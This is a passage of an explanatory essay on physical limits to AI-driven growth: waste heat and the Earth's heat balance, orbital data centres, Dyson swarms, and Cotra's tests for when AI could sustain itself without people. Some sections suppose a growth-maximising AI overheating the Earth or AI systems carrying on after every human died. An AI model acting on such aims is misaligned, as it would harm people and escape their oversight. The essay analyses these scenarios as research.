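Using fossil fuels, uranium or fusion fuel adds new heat, because their energy would otherwise have stayed stored. Solar power beamed down from satellites also adds heat, because the sunlight would otherwise have missed the Earth. Wind turbines and dams do not, because they take energy from air and water that the Sun has already set in motion, and friction would soon have turned that energy into heat anyway.

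Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, treat solar power as safe for the same reason. That is only partly right, because a dark panel absorbs light that the ground beneath it would have reflected. Balbi and Lingam's equation for this can be applied to Binder's solar film, which receives 200 watts of sunlight per square metre and delivers 40 watts of electricity. Suppose that bright desert sand reflects 35% of the light and the film reflects 10%:

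200 × (0.35 − 0.10) = 50 watts of extra heat per square metre

Each watt of electricity from the desert therefore adds 1.25 watts of heat to the planet. This already includes the heat released when someone uses the electricity, because that energy came from the absorbed sunlight. The table makes the same comparison for other sources, assuming that cropland reflects 20% of sunlight and the sea about 6%.

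| Source | Extra heat per watt of electricity |
|---|---|
| Solar film on the sea | about zero |
| Solar film on cropland | 0.5 W |
| Solar film on bright desert | 1.25 W |
| Power beamed from space | slightly over 1 W |
| Gas plant, 60% efficient | 1.7 W |
| Nuclear plant, 33% efficient | 3 W |

Balbi and Lingam's own comparison is more favorable to solar power. They find that it adds at most about 30% as much heat as other sources for the same energy, but their formula counts all the light a panel absorbs as useful power, so they describe the result as a lower bound. Better cells would bring real panels closer to that bound, and so would a coating that reflected the infrared light the cells can't use.

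Covering the Sahara's roughly 9 million square kilometres with solar panels would yield about 370 TW of electricity, 19 times today's energy supply. The panels would add 0.9 watts of heat per square metre, averaged over the globe. Covering all land would deliver 6 PW and add roughly 9 watts per square metre, if land reflects 25% of sunlight on average. That would warm the Earth by 2.6 °C before climate feedbacks. Nuclear plants delivering the same 6 PW would release 18 PW of heat and warm the Earth by 10 °C.

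Carbon dioxide from fossil fuels is a bigger problem than their waste heat. The waste heat would stop once the fuel ran out, but burning all the world's recoverable coal would raise the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air about eightfold. Those three doublings would add roughly 12 watts per square metre of heating, much of which would persist for centuries.

### Forecasts of when heat becomes a limit

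Balbi and Lingam quote the Soviet climatologist Mikhail Budyko, who wrote in 1969 that if energy use kept growing at the rate of his day, the heat it released would be comparable to the energy from the Sun in less than two hundred years. Reaching that level from the roughly 6 TW used in 1969 would take growth of about 5% a year. At that rate, energy use would be almost 100 TW by now, but it is a fifth of that.

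The physicist Thomas Murphy popularized the argument in a 2011 blog post, *Galactic-Scale Energy*. He assumed growth of 2.3% a year, because that multiplies energy use by ten each century, and called his own assumptions "deeply flawed". He repeated the calculation in *Limits to economic growth*, a 2022 comment in *Nature Physics*, starting from 18 TW. In that calculation, the Earth's surface reaches the boiling point of water in just over 400 years. He meant this to show that energy use can't keep growing at its historical rate, not as a prediction. He thinks it is more realistic that energy use will peak and then decline, perhaps within decades.

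Balbi and Lingam conclude that growth in energy use of around 1% a year would make a planet like the Earth uninhabitable within about 1,000 years, counting from about 1800. By their formula, 6 °C of warming takes roughly 10 PW of new heat, which 1% growth would produce after about 960 years, or around 2760. Growth of 2% would produce it by around 2280, but that projection puts today's energy use at three times its real level. Starting from today's actual supply, 2% growth would produce that much heat by around 2340.

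One of their results looks like a mistake. They say a civilisation on such a planet could reach a Kardashev level of at most 0.85 to 0.9, whatever its growth rate. On Earth, those levels correspond to only 0.6 to 2 watts per square metre. That is less than the greenhouse heating they cite for the present day, so it can't be the point at which the oceans disappear.

### The "Kelvin Limit"

The most alarming date comes from Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*. They define the "Kelvin Limit" as the point at which waste heat pushes the Earth's surface to 100 °C. The time until then is

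t = k/r, where k = ln[(P_sun / D₀) × ((T₂/T₀)⁴ − 1)]

P_sun is the sunlight the Earth absorbs, D₀ is present energy use, r is the yearly growth rate of energy use, and T₀ and T₂ are the starting and boiling temperatures. The calculation gives k = 10, which means the Earth would reach the boiling temperature in 1,000 years at 1% growth and in 67 years at 15%.

The 15% is the recent yearly growth in data centres' power use. Nachtrieb and Smith apply it to the world's entire energy consumption, 633 EJ a year, which assumes that the energy used by cars, steel mills and central heating grows just as fast. If the rate applied only to the 55 GW that data centres now use, it would take about 100 years to reach the limit, not 67. They also list things that could slow AI's growth much sooner, including electricity prices, more efficient hardware and a shortage of text to train on.

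The calculation has two further problems. First, a k of 10 requires a starting temperature of 255 K, the temperature of an Earth without a greenhouse effect. Starting from the actual 288 K lowers k to 9.3 and the time to 62 years, a small correction because k is a logarithm. Second, oceans warm slowly. By the paper's figures, all the energy used over those 67 years would heat the world's seawater by about 16 °C, even if none escaped to space. After 67 years there would be enough power to bring the Earth to 100 °C eventually, but reaching that temperature would take longer. Land and surface water would heat up much sooner than the deep sea.

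A blog post about the paper, *The Kelvin Limit* (2026), calls the 67 years an upper bound because people could not survive anywhere near 100 °C. This is right for the growth that Nachtrieb and Smith assume, under which warming of 12 °C before feedbacks would take about 47 years. Their starting figure includes all the energy the world uses, although the post suggests that they count only the energy for running data centres, not building them.

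The next table starts from today's 19 TW and treats all added energy as new heat. The slowest growth rate is last year's, the middle one is Nachtrieb and Smith's 15%, and the fastest is about what Binder calculates for full automation.

| New heat | Doubling every 41 years | Every 4.6 years | Every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 PW: like doubled carbon dioxide | 276 years | 31 years | 7 years |
| 7.3 PW: runaway in the single-column model | 353 years | 40 years | 9 years |
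| 20 PW: 11 °C before feedbacks | 413 years | 46 years | 10 years |
| 220 PW: 100 °C by the simple formula | 555 years | 62 years | 13.5 years |

Physics does not fix these rates, and small changes in them move the dates by centuries, so the dates are much less certain than the levels of heat.

Economists also object to such extrapolations on the grounds that an economy can grow without using more energy. *Revisiting the physical limits to economic growth* (Abbot and Malani, 2025) combines simple economic models with a model of the planet's heat. It reports that, depending on the assumptions, waste heat either never constrains the economy or does so within a few hundred years. In the combined model, faster population growth can postpone the limit because more people make more innovations. AI researchers might have the same effect without adding to the population. But the model describes an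 economy whose growth depends on people, so it is weak evidence about one that builds its own workers.

*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) argues that fundamental physical limits are too far away to block explosive growth this century. Its examples include the speed of light and the Landauer limit but not the Earth's heat balance, which is a much closer limit. The argument still holds for the first few years, because an economy doubling every year could grow a hundredfold before its waste heat had as much warming effect as a doubling of carbon dioxide. After that, continued growth on Earth would soon make the planet dangerous for people.

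### A heat limit for nanomachines

In *Nanomedicine, Volume I*, nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas (1999) calculated, without assuming any growth rate, that human technology could safely release at most about 10¹⁵ watts (1 PW) of heat. The nanorobots he describes would give off about 10 million watts per cubic metre, so 1 PW would allow 100 million cubic metres of them. Shared among ten billion people, that is about 10 kilograms of working nanorobots per person, releasing 100 kW of heat.

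The heat balance suggests that Freitas's limit is cautious, though he calls it "fairly liberal". One petawatt adds 2 watts per square metre, which is less than the heating from the greenhouse gases people have already added. He reports speculation by climatologists that 2 PW might melt the polar ice caps. That would be a catastrophe for coastal cities but would leave most of the Earth habitable. His figure is better understood as the most heat that would leave the present climate roughly intact.

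Freitas later applied the idea to machines that copy themselves by consuming living things. In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy* (2000), he assumed that they would need about 100 MJ for each kilogram they processed. At that rate, they could process about 300 billion tonnes a year while keeping their heat below 1 PW. If they released more heat, regardless of the effect on the climate, they could work faster, but the heat would also make them easier to detect.

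Zhu and Zhu give no limit in watts, no growth rate and no date. They expect AI to save energy at first, for example by planning better shipping routes, and then to use far more than it saved as automated industry expands. They recommend reinvesting the savings in AI while keeping the world's total heat output no higher than it is now. That total is tiny, though. Data centres release about a ten-thousandth of a watt per square metre, averaged over the Earth, so they would have to grow ten-thousandfold to add one watt per square metre. Zhu and Zhu's warning against running a planet right at its limit is better supported, since no model can predict exactly where the limit lies.

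### Ways around the limit

More efficient machines produce the same amount of heat per joule, but they do more with each joule. If chips reach the efficiency that Epoch considers possible, a brain-equivalent of computing would need 2 watts, and Freitas's 1 PW could run 500 trillion brain-equivalents. The heat limit therefore constrains heavy industry much more than computing. But if the owners use every saving to expand, and energy use doubles every year, a tenfold gain in efficiency postpones the limit by just over three years.

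Another approach is to let in less sunlight. Balbi and Lingam mention reflective particles in the atmosphere, shades in space and even moving the Earth to a wider orbit. Offsetting 2 PW of waste heat would require cutting absorbed sunlight by 1.6%, and offsetting 20 PW would require a 16% cut. Freitas rejects giant sunshades because he says they would devastate photosynthesis. That seems too sweeping for a 1.6% reduction, but a 16% reduction could seriously harm crops and would cut solar farms' output by a sixth. It would also be dangerous, because the full heat would return if the shade failed while the machines were running.

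If all sunlight were blocked, the Earth with today's atmosphere could shed about 120 PW of machine heat at its present temperature. That is some 6,400 times today's energy supply, but nearly all plants would die. Halving the carbon dioxide in the air would make room for only about 2 PW. According to Freitas, removing every greenhouse gas would raise his limit by at most 10 to 20 times.

The remaining option is to move power-hungry work off the planet. Satellites radiate their heat into space, where it doesn't warm the Earth. Data centres in orbit would add almost no heat to the Earth if they sent down only their results, whereas all the power beamed down from orbiting power stations would end up as heat on Earth. Zhu and Zhu point out that rocket launches also release heat, so each data centre has to run in orbit long enough to keep at least that much heat off the Earth. Reaching low orbit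 requires at least 33 MJ per kilogram, and equipment that uses 100 watts per kilogram gives off that much heat in four days. Real rockets use many times the minimum, so the actual time would be weeks or months.

### Could AI boil the oceans?

People who worry about AI sometimes say that a superintelligence might boil the oceans. Nachtrieb and Smith's figure for the volume of seawater, 1.386 billion cubic kilometres, gives a mass of about 1.4 × 10²¹ kilograms. Heating that from about 4 °C to 100 °C takes 5 × 10²⁶ joules, and turning it into steam takes another 3 × 10²⁷. (Strictly speaking, the oceans would evaporate more than boil, because the weight of the steam would raise the pressure and with it the boiling point.)

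Fossil fuels don't hold enough energy to make Earth too hot through waste heat alone. Burning all the coal, oil and gas in Nachtrieb and Smith's inventory would release enough heat to warm the oceans by about a tenth of a degree, not counting the much larger greenhouse effect. Fusion could supply enough energy, because seawater contains deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen that can serve as fusion fuel. Nachtrieb and Smith estimate that this deuterium holds 1.6 × 10³¹ joules, over 4,000 times the energy needed to evaporate the oceans.

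Boiling the oceans is physically possible but would be slow. If machines released 200 PW more heat than the planet could radiate away, evaporating the oceans would take about 600 years. With an excess of 7 PW, it would take about 17,000 years.

It also seems unlikely that anyone would want to. With output doubling every year, going from 20 PW to 220 PW would take about three and a half years. An AI that cared only about growth might value those extra doublings, but it could get them in space without surrounding its factories with steam. An industry able to run 220 PW of fusion plants could probably also build solar collectors in orbit. The case for staying on Earth would be stronger if moving into space took decades or if a rival were about to win a war.

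A smaller overshoot is a more realistic danger. Whoever owns a power plant gets all its electricity, but the heat spreads over the whole planet. Competing countries or companies could each have reason to add more plants even after the total had become dangerous. If energy use doubled every year, it would take only about three years to go from causing as much warming as a doubling of carbon dioxide to reaching a thousand times today's level. Countries would have only those three years to negotiate a limit.

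## Producing energy and running AI in space

A data centre in orbit would leave the Earth's heat balance almost untouched and would get more sunlight. A satellite that follows the line between day and night receives the full 1,360 watts per square metre nearly all the time, compared with an average of about 200 at a sunny site on the ground. The same solar cell would produce about seven times as much energy in orbit, and the data centre would need no batteries for the night.

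In exchange, the owner has to launch everything, cool it without air or water, and replace it when it fails.

### One satellite, worked through

SpaceX plans to run AI on a satellite called AI1, which carries about as many chips as one advanced rack on the ground. SpaceX's project page, *Starmind*, lists the satellite's computers at 120 kW on average and 150 kW at peak, with 70 kW per ton of satellite. The design is still changing, and Engadget's *SpaceX to use NVIDIA GPUs for its Starmind project* gives an average of 175 kW, with larger radiators.

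If the solar cells convert 25% of the light, each square metre yields 340 watts, so producing 120 kW takes about 350 square metres, a third more than a tennis court. On the ground, producing the same average power would take 2,400 square metres of these cells.

All 120 kW turns into heat, which can leave only as infrared radiation. A flat radiator that sheds heat P from both faces at temperature T needs an area of

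A = P / (2 × ε × σ × T⁴)

where σ is the Stefan-Boltzmann constant and ε, the emissivity, measures how well the surface radiates compared with an ideal one. The table assumes an emissivity of 0.9 and panels edge-on to the Sun.

| Radiator temperature | Heat shed per m² of panel | Area for 120 kW |
|---|---|---|
| 7 °C | 630 W | 191 m² |
| 27 °C | 830 W | 145 m² |
| 47 °C | 1,070 W | 112 m² |
| 77 °C | 1,530 W | 78 m² |

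Heat from the Earth increases these radiator areas by roughly a tenth. AI1 has 110 square metres of double-sided radiators, according to New Atlas' *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*, so they would have to run at around 50 °C, or nearly 70 °C at peak load, which chips can tolerate. If that figure counted both faces, the radiators would have to run at about 110 °C, which is too hot for ordinary chips.

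No spacecraft has cooled computers on this scale. Tom's Hardware cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that the International Space Station sheds about 70 kW through 422 square metres of radiator, which cost up to $500 million. AI1 would have to shed nearly seven times as much heat per square metre. Its radiators would run hotter than the station's, which are kept close to freezing point, but that accounts for only a factor of about two. SpaceX would have to make up the rest through better orientation and less spare capacity.

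The satellite also has to be very light. At 70 kW per tonne, a satellite with a peak power of 150 kW can weigh only 2.1 tonnes. That is less than 5 kilograms per square metre of solar panel and radiator, including the computers, pumps and engines.

*Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (2026) proposes saving weight by combining solar cells, chips and radiator in the same panels, so that pumps don't have to carry heat to a separate radiator. A dark, flat panel that faces the Sun and radiates from both sides settles at about 58 °C. Using the panel's electricity to run chips on its back doesn't raise its average temperature, because the panel already absorbed that energy as sunlight.

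### Launch cost, radiation and replacement

Launching a kilogram now costs $1,500 to $2,900, according to Free Press Journal's *AI Data Centres In Space*, so putting one AI1 into orbit would cost $3.2 million to $6.2 million. *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design*, by Google's Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues (2025), extrapolates from past cost reductions and concludes that launches may cost $200 per kilogram or less by the mid-2030s.

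At $200 per kilogram, launching a satellite costs roughly as much as powering its computers on the ground. Running 120 kW of computers for five years takes 5.3 million kilowatt-hours, which cost about $420,000 at 8 cents each. Launching 2.1 tonnes costs about the same. At today's prices, launch costs the equivalent of 60 cents to $1.20 per kilowatt-hour, not counting the satellite itself.

Electricity is also a small part of the cost of AI, so even free power would save little. Binder's figures imply that a server with eight chips costs at least about $300,000. At that price, the satellite's 72 chips would cost $2.7 million, more than six times the five-year electricity bill. Putting a data centre in orbit saves the cost of land, a building and a grid connection, but adds the cost of its own panels, radiators and steering.

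Chip failures could cancel much of the saving, because nobody can repair the chips in orbit. Fast particles in space flip bits in a computer's memory and gradually damage its circuits. If 4% of the chips failed each year, the satellite would lose an average of a tenth of its computing power over five years, worth about $270,000. Google exposed its chips to a proton beam equivalent to five years of radiation, but that test didn't cover pumps, joints or solar panels. SpaceX also expects each satellite in its Starlink internet network to last about five years, according to *Green light for Starmind* (Wall, 2026).

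A better argument for going to orbit is speed. SpaceX calls orbital computing the fastest way to expand because finding power on Earth is becoming harder. Local opposition strengthens that case. CBS News' *SpaceX gets FCC approval for 1 million satellites to build data centers* reports that American voters approved dozens of proposals to restrict data centres in the 2026 midterm elections. A company that can't get a grid connection for years might pay a large premium to run its chips now. But orbit is faster only if rockets and satellite factories expand faster than power plants do.

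### The plans, and what has flown

In January 2026 SpaceX asked the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) for permission to launch up to a million satellites. The FCC approved the plan on 25 November. IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump's FCC Clears Elon Musk's Million-Satellite Plan Despite Concerns Over Collisions* (2026) lists the deadlines: one working satellite by November 2033, 100,000 by 2035, 500,000 by 2038 and the full million by 2040.

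The approval does not yet let SpaceX deploy satellites above 600 kilometres. The company must first file a final plan for preventing debris and get a modified licence. SpaceX's *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026) gives an example layout of 998,240 satellites, all above 680 kilometres, so none of them could be deployed until those conditions are met. Half would pass through the Earth's shadow for up to about a third of each orbit, so they would need batteries or would have to stop working there.

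A million AI1 satellites at 120 kW each would use 120 GW, more than twice the IEA's figure for all data centres in 2025 but only 0.6% of world energy supply. If each satellite lasted five years, SpaceX would have to replace 200,000 a year. At 200 tonnes per flight, that would take about 2,100 launches a year of Starship, its new reusable rocket. SpaceX's record for orbital flights in one year is 165, set in 2025 with a smaller rocket. *The heart of Starmind* (Wall, 2026) reports that Musk is aiming for 30 Starship launches a day by 2030.

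Google's Project Suncatcher is more tentative. Its design has 81 satellites flying within one kilometre of a central point and exchanging data by laser. A prototype reached orbit on 1 October 2026 (Beals, *Our Project Suncatcher prototype satellite is in orbit*, 2026). It carries four of Google's AI chips and about one kilowatt of solar panels. According to WXXI News' *Google launches Project Suncatcher, a step towards AI data centers in space* (2026), the chips can run for only 15 minutes at a time because of heat, and the radiators are among the heaviest parts. Google plans to launch two more satellites in 2027 to test the laser links.

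The startup Starcloud launched a single Nvidia H100 chip into orbit in November 2025 and ran a Google AI model on it. None of SpaceX's Starmind satellites had flown by early December 2026. SpaceX hopes to launch one in the third quarter of 2027, though its stock-market filing gave 2028 as the earliest date for deployment. The flights so far show that AI chips can work in orbit, but they provide little evidence about whether a full rack could be cooled there for five years.

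### The critics' case

The need to shed heat makes orbital data centres heavier and more expensive, but not impossible. Engadget's *SpaceX gets FCC approval to deploy 1 million satellites* quotes the astrophysicist Adam Becker, who says "it's not going to happen" because of "basic physical limits" on radiating the heat from so many satellites. Physics does limit how much heat each square metre can shed, but every satellite carries its own radiator, so adding more satellites doesn't make each one harder to cool.

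The risk of collision rises with the number of satellites, and people have launched only about 28,000 since 1957. SpaceX replies that its system would occupy 0.005% of the space between 500 and 2,000 kilometres up, but that is a poor measure of risk because satellites travel at more than seven kilometres per second. The company's record is better evidence, with one inactive satellite in orbit after more than 20,000 satellite-years of operation. But if one in a thousand of the million satellites failed before SpaceX could steer it down, the company would leave 200 dead satellites in orbit every year, and at the higher altitudes the thin air would take centuries to bring them down.

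Amazon called SpaceX's plan a "lofty ambition rather than a real plan", according to L.A. Times' *SpaceX gets approval for 1 million data center satellites* (2026), but Amazon is building a rival internet network and has reason to dismiss it. SpaceX's own warning to investors is stronger evidence, because the company wants their money. SpaceX told them its orbital computing was unproven and might never be commercially viable, according to a Reuters report cited by Via Satellite (2026).

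### From 100 GW a year to factories on the Moon

In a February 2026 memo reported by TechSpot, Musk calculated that launching a million tonnes of satellites a year, with 100 kW of computing per tonne, would add 100 GW of AI capacity annually. At the 70 kW per ton that SpaceX now gives for AI1, the same mass would add 70 GW. Musk has also described a path to 1 TW a year, which at 100 kW per tonne would require launching ten million tonnes a year, or 137 Starship flights a day.

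As the next step, he proposed factories on the Moon and a mass driver, a long electromagnetic track that launches cargo into space. Manufacturing Digital's *Manufacturing on the Moon* quotes his target of 500 to 1,000 TW a year. The table compares these rates with today's energy supply of 19 TW.

| Added each year | Time to reach 19 TW if nothing wears out | Largest fleet if satellites last five years |
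|---|---|---|
| 100 GW | 190 years | 0.5 TW |
| 1 TW | 19 years | 5 TW |
| 1,000 TW | one week | 5,000 TW |

If the electricity replaced fuel, the times could fall to as little as a third, but the last column matters more. If satellites last five years, adding a constant 100 GW a year levels off at 500 GW, far below 19 TW, because each new satellite then only replaces an old one. Sustaining 19 TW would take 3.8 TW of new satellites a year.

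Launching from the Moon is much easier than launching from Earth. Escaping the Moon's gravity takes 2.8 MJ per kilogram, less than a tenth of the minimum for reaching low Earth orbit, and there is no air to slow the cargo. Adding 1,000 TW of capacity a year at 100 kW per tonne of satellite would require launching ten billion tonnes annually, about five times the world's steel production. The launches would take only 0.9 TW. Making the satellites at 80 MJ per kilogram, close to what industry now uses for aluminium, would take 25 TW, more than humanity's entire energy supply.

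Musk wrote that this would "harness a non-trivial percentage of the Sun's power". If collecting capacity grew by a steady 1,000 TW a year, reaching 1% of the Sun's power would take 3.8 billion years, and reaching a millionth would take 380,000 years. Reaching either within a human lifetime requires factories that build more factories.

### Taking Mercury apart

In 1960 the physicist Freeman Dyson suggested that an advanced civilisation might surround its star with collectors. People now usually imagine a Dyson swarm, a vast number of separate collectors on their own orbits, because a solid shell would be unstable. In *Eternity in Six Hours* (2013), Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg worked out how to build one. They wanted to know why no aliens have arrived from other galaxies, and the title refers to their estimate that six hours of the Sun's output could launch probes to every galaxy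 within reach.

Their plan is to convert Mercury into collectors. Mercury is close to the Sun, rich in metal and has no atmosphere to speak of. Solar panels power machines that mine the planet and throw the material into space, where factories turn it into more collectors, and these power more mining. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that

- the project starts with one square kilometre of panels;
- a third of the sunlight becomes useful energy, and a tenth of that lifts material off the planet;
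- half of Mercury's material is fit for collectors;
- it takes five years to turn rock into a working collector.

Half of Mercury's mass, spread over a sphere around the Sun at Mercury's distance, comes to 3.9 kilograms per square metre, equivalent to a sheet of iron half a millimetre thick. Sunlight there delivers about 9,100 watts per square metre. After the two deductions, 300 of those watts go into lifting material off Mercury, which takes 9 MJ per kilogram. Each square metre of collector can therefore lift 1,060 kilograms a year, of which 530 are usable, enough to build another 136 square metres of collector.

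Without the five-year delay, a collector would take under three days to gather enough energy to extract its own mass in new material from Mercury. With the delay, the equation for construction lags gives a growth rate of 0.98 a year, or a doubling every eight and a half months. On these figures, the machines would finish dismantling Mercury in about 35 years. Armstrong and Sandberg's own simulation gives 31 years, with most of the mass removed in the last four.

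Pulling Mercury apart against its own gravity takes 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules, which the Sun puts out in about 80 minutes. A tenth of the useful energy goes into lifting material, which leaves 81 MJ to process each kilogram lifted. That would be enough to refine most metals but far too little to make computer chips. The finished swarm would deliver a third of the Sun's output, almost seven trillion times today's energy supply, and would shade the Earth unless its builders left a gap.

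Errors in these numbers change the result less than one might expect. If making a collector took ten years instead of five, the calculation gives about 60 years. If each square metre could lift only a hundredth as much material, the answer would be about 125 years. Because growth is exponential, a few more doublings make up for a bad estimate, but only if the machines can copy themselves at all. The table lists the assumptions that matter most.

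| Assumption | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Machines mine, refine and build without people | Robots have brought back at most a few kilograms from other worlds, and none has ever worked on Mercury's surface |
| They make every part they need from local rock | Nobody has built such a system, even on Earth |
| They can reach half the planet's mass | Most of Mercury's metal is in a hot core under about 400 km of rock |
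| Launchers reach 4.25 km per second with bulk cargo | Experimental guns have reached such speeds only with small projectiles |
| Collectors survive near the Sun | A dark, flat panel there would reach about 260 °C, at which ordinary silicon cells barely work |
| Collection, processing and steering keep pace at every scale | No test exists |

Mirrors that focus sunlight on heat engines might solve the temperature problem. The need for machines to make all their own parts is more serious, and Armstrong and Sandberg assume that advanced automation will meet it. Their calculation shows that neither energy nor raw material rules out a swarm within decades. It is much weaker evidence that anyone could start one soon, because a complete industry has to be delivered along with the first square kilometre of collectors.

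### What would still have to come from Earth

Orbital data centres would get their power from the Sun but depend on the ground for nearly everything else. AI1's first chips will come from Nvidia. Later ones are supposed to come from Terafab, a $119 billion chip plant that SpaceX is planning with Tesla. SpaceX is building the satellite factory in Bastrop, Texas. Each satellite would have to be replaced after five years, which amounts to ongoing maintenance, although Musk describes orbital computing in his memo as needing none. If launches stopped, a fleet of evenly mixed ages would lose a fifth of its original satellites each year and have none left after five years.

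*AI Infrastructure in Space* (2026) lists human maintenance as one of the things that data centres on Earth are designed around. Computers in orbit would have no technicians to replace failed parts, but they would still depend on the people who run the mines, chip factories and launch sites.

Factories on the Moon could start by making the heaviest parts of satellites, such as frames, radiators and solar panels, and import the chips. Each launch from Earth would then support more satellites, but imports would still limit production. If chips and other delicate parts made up 5% of a satellite's mass, a million tonnes of imports a year would be enough for 20 million tonnes of satellites, or 2 TW at Musk's ratio. His 1,000 TW a year would require 500 million tonnes of imports a year, so the Moon would need its own chip factories long before it reached that rate. For the Mercury swarm, importing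 even a millionth of the material would mean launching 165 trillion tonnes, which would take 165 million years at a million tonnes a year.

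## What it would take for AI to do without people

Solar power in orbit would free an AI system from the electricity grid but not from the people who make its chips. Sceptics often sum up this dependence by saying that AI needs human infrastructure, which can mean any of these:

- AI needs some physical infrastructure. This will always be true, because every computer takes matter and energy.
- AI needs infrastructure that humans built. This will be true at the start, since a first superintelligence would run on chips and power plants that people made. It would stop being true once machines had replaced that equipment with their own.
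- AI needs people to keep the infrastructure running. This is true today, and the dispute is over how long it will stay true.

AI would stop without electricity, so it needs physical infrastructure such as power plants. It would need people for that reason only if nothing else could run the plants. AI would not need people merely because they had built the plants.

### What counts as self-sufficient

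In January 2026, Cotra set out a test in Planned Obsolescence for whether AI could do without people. She calls a population of AI systems self-sufficient if, after every human suddenly died, it could go on making copies of itself indefinitely, using the chips, factories, power plants and robots it already had.

Besides staying switched on, the systems would have to find new materials as old deposits ran out and survive rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms, which can damage power grids. Cotra's forecast is slightly looser than her definition, since it concerns AI that could carry on for centuries.

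A group of data centres with solar panels, repair robots and ten years' worth of spare parts would fail the test, even if its population of AI copies grew at first. If better software let each chip run twice as many copies each year, the population would grow a thousandfold in those ten years, then disappear when the last chips failed. Cotra expects AI systems on their own to begin with software improvements of this kind, but these would eventually run out and the systems would have to make chips.

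An AI that ran the whole economy with the help of a thousand workers would also fail the test, because the test removes those workers. How badly it failed would depend on their jobs. Robots might soon replace a thousand people who load boxes, but not the only thousand people who can repair lithography machines. Cotra expects a period in which a few people still do scattered tasks along the supply chain and nobody can tell how replaceable they are.

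The hardest case is an AI that knows how to do every job but lacks the machines, perhaps because people still run the power plants. If everyone died, it would have to build robots before its fuel and spare parts ran out. It might succeed, but it would not have been self-sufficient when people died. Cotra deliberately makes the definition depend on deployment. She expects chipmakers and AI companies to automate as fast as they can, and doubts that regulation, habit or physical bottlenecks would delay the AI industry by more than a couple of years once the ability existed. Someone who expects a longer delay could agree with her about what AI will be able to do and still expect self-sufficiency to come later.

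### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

Self-sufficiency is a yes-or-no condition, but a later post by Cotra in Planned Obsolescence adds a measure of degree. For any sector of the economy, Cotra compares how much output would fall if the humans stopped working with how much it would fall if the machines did. In farming today, output would fall by 100% without people and by well over 90% without machines. The two losses add up to more than 100% because people and machines make each other more productive.

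She defines adequacy as the point at which AI systems and their machines can produce anything at all without people. At parity, losing the AI would reduce output more than losing the people would. At supremacy, output would rise if the people left, as in chess, where a human partner can now only slow a computer down. The table illustrates the scale with invented figures.

| | Output with both | Without humans | Without AI |
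|---|---|---|---|
| Before adequacy | 100 | 0 | 60 |
| Adequacy | 100 | 1 | 40 |
| Parity | 100 | 45 | 40 |
| Supremacy | 100 | 105 | 5 |

Cotra applies the scale to AI research and to AI production, by which she means everything needed to make and run AI systems, including chip factories and power plants. She expects AI to reach adequacy in research within a couple of years and wouldn't be shocked if it already had. She expects parity a couple of years after that and supremacy within another year, around 2031.

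AI would automate production after research. Cotra expects the AI that emerges from automated research to learn physical skills from far less data than today's systems need. The main work left would then be deploying it widely and building enough robots. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, she guessed that AI would beat the best human experts at all remote work in the early 2030s. It could then take another year or two for AI to run the chip factories, make repairs and supply raw materials, though she was very unsure how hard that would be.

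Adequacy in production is slightly weaker than self-sufficiency. If machines working alone could replace only half of the equipment that wore out each year, they would still be producing something, but the whole system would shrink towards nothing. A self-sufficient system has to replace its equipment faster than it wears out.

### From quartz to a running chip

*Machine Intelligence Infrastructure*, Globaia's interactive map of the AI supply chain, covers 109 stages, from quartz deposits 380 million years old to online services. At 32 of these stages, a single company, country or site controls most of the world's supply.

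In the main line of chip production, furnaces turn quartz into silicon, and other plants purify the silicon and grow it into a single crystal, often 30 centimetres across and at least a metre long, according to course notes from the University of Illinois. Saws slice the crystal into wafers. In the fab, machines coat each wafer with a light-sensitive layer, project a pattern onto it, wash away the parts that the light has weakened and treat the silicon underneath. They repeat this with different patterns until they have built the transistors and wiring. Other machines then cut the wafer into chips.

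The table gives a rough outline of who does what along the way.

| Stage | What machines mostly do | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Quartz and metal mines | Drill, crush and haul, with driverless trucks at some large mines | Plan the digging, clear blockages, repair the equipment |
| Silicon and wafers | Melt, purify, grow crystals and slice them | Load furnaces, replace worn parts, trace impurities |
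| Lithography machines | Shape and measure the parts | Assemble, install and adjust the machines |
| Chip fab | Carry and process the wafers | Repair tools, find the causes of defects, set up new processes |
| Data centre | Balance the load, detect faults, control cooling | Build it, lay cables, replace chips and pumps |
| Power plant and grid | Adjust output from second to second | Supply fuel, inspect and overhaul the plant, repair lines |

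A data centre can use millions of gallons of water a day for cooling, according to the IMF's *Inside the AI-Led Resource Race* (2025), so it may need a waterworks as well as a power plant.

Chip fabs are among the most automated factories in the world. In a modern fab, overhead carriers move wafers between machines in sealed boxes, and software routes each batch. Yet TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the advanced AI chips, employs tens of thousands of people. Staffing varies much more among power plants. A solar farm can run for weeks with nobody on site, while a nuclear plant typically employs several hundred people. In both industries, machines do most of the routine work, and people handle faults, overhauls and construction.

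Nobody seems to know exactly how much human work remains. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate in the magazine Asterisk, Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee both had to guess. Lee supposed that fabs had already automated most routine tasks and kept people mainly to fix machines, but said he didn't know the industry well. Cotra said that someone should map the whole chain and record what humans and robots do at each step. Epoch AI has made a first map for research, splitting the work of an AI company into more than sixty tasks and rating each from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it.

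Cotra guesses that sustaining today's AI systems takes tens of millions of people, and Lee didn't object. That would be roughly 1% of the world's workers. The guess could easily be wrong by a factor of several, partly because it is unclear whom to count. For example, a miner whose copper goes mostly into houses also supplies a little to data centres.

A long chain makes partial automation much less useful. Suppose that each of Globaia's 109 stages had a 99% chance of running for a year without people, that one failure would stop the whole chain, and that the failures were independent. The chance that everything would keep running is

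0.99¹⁰⁹ = 0.33

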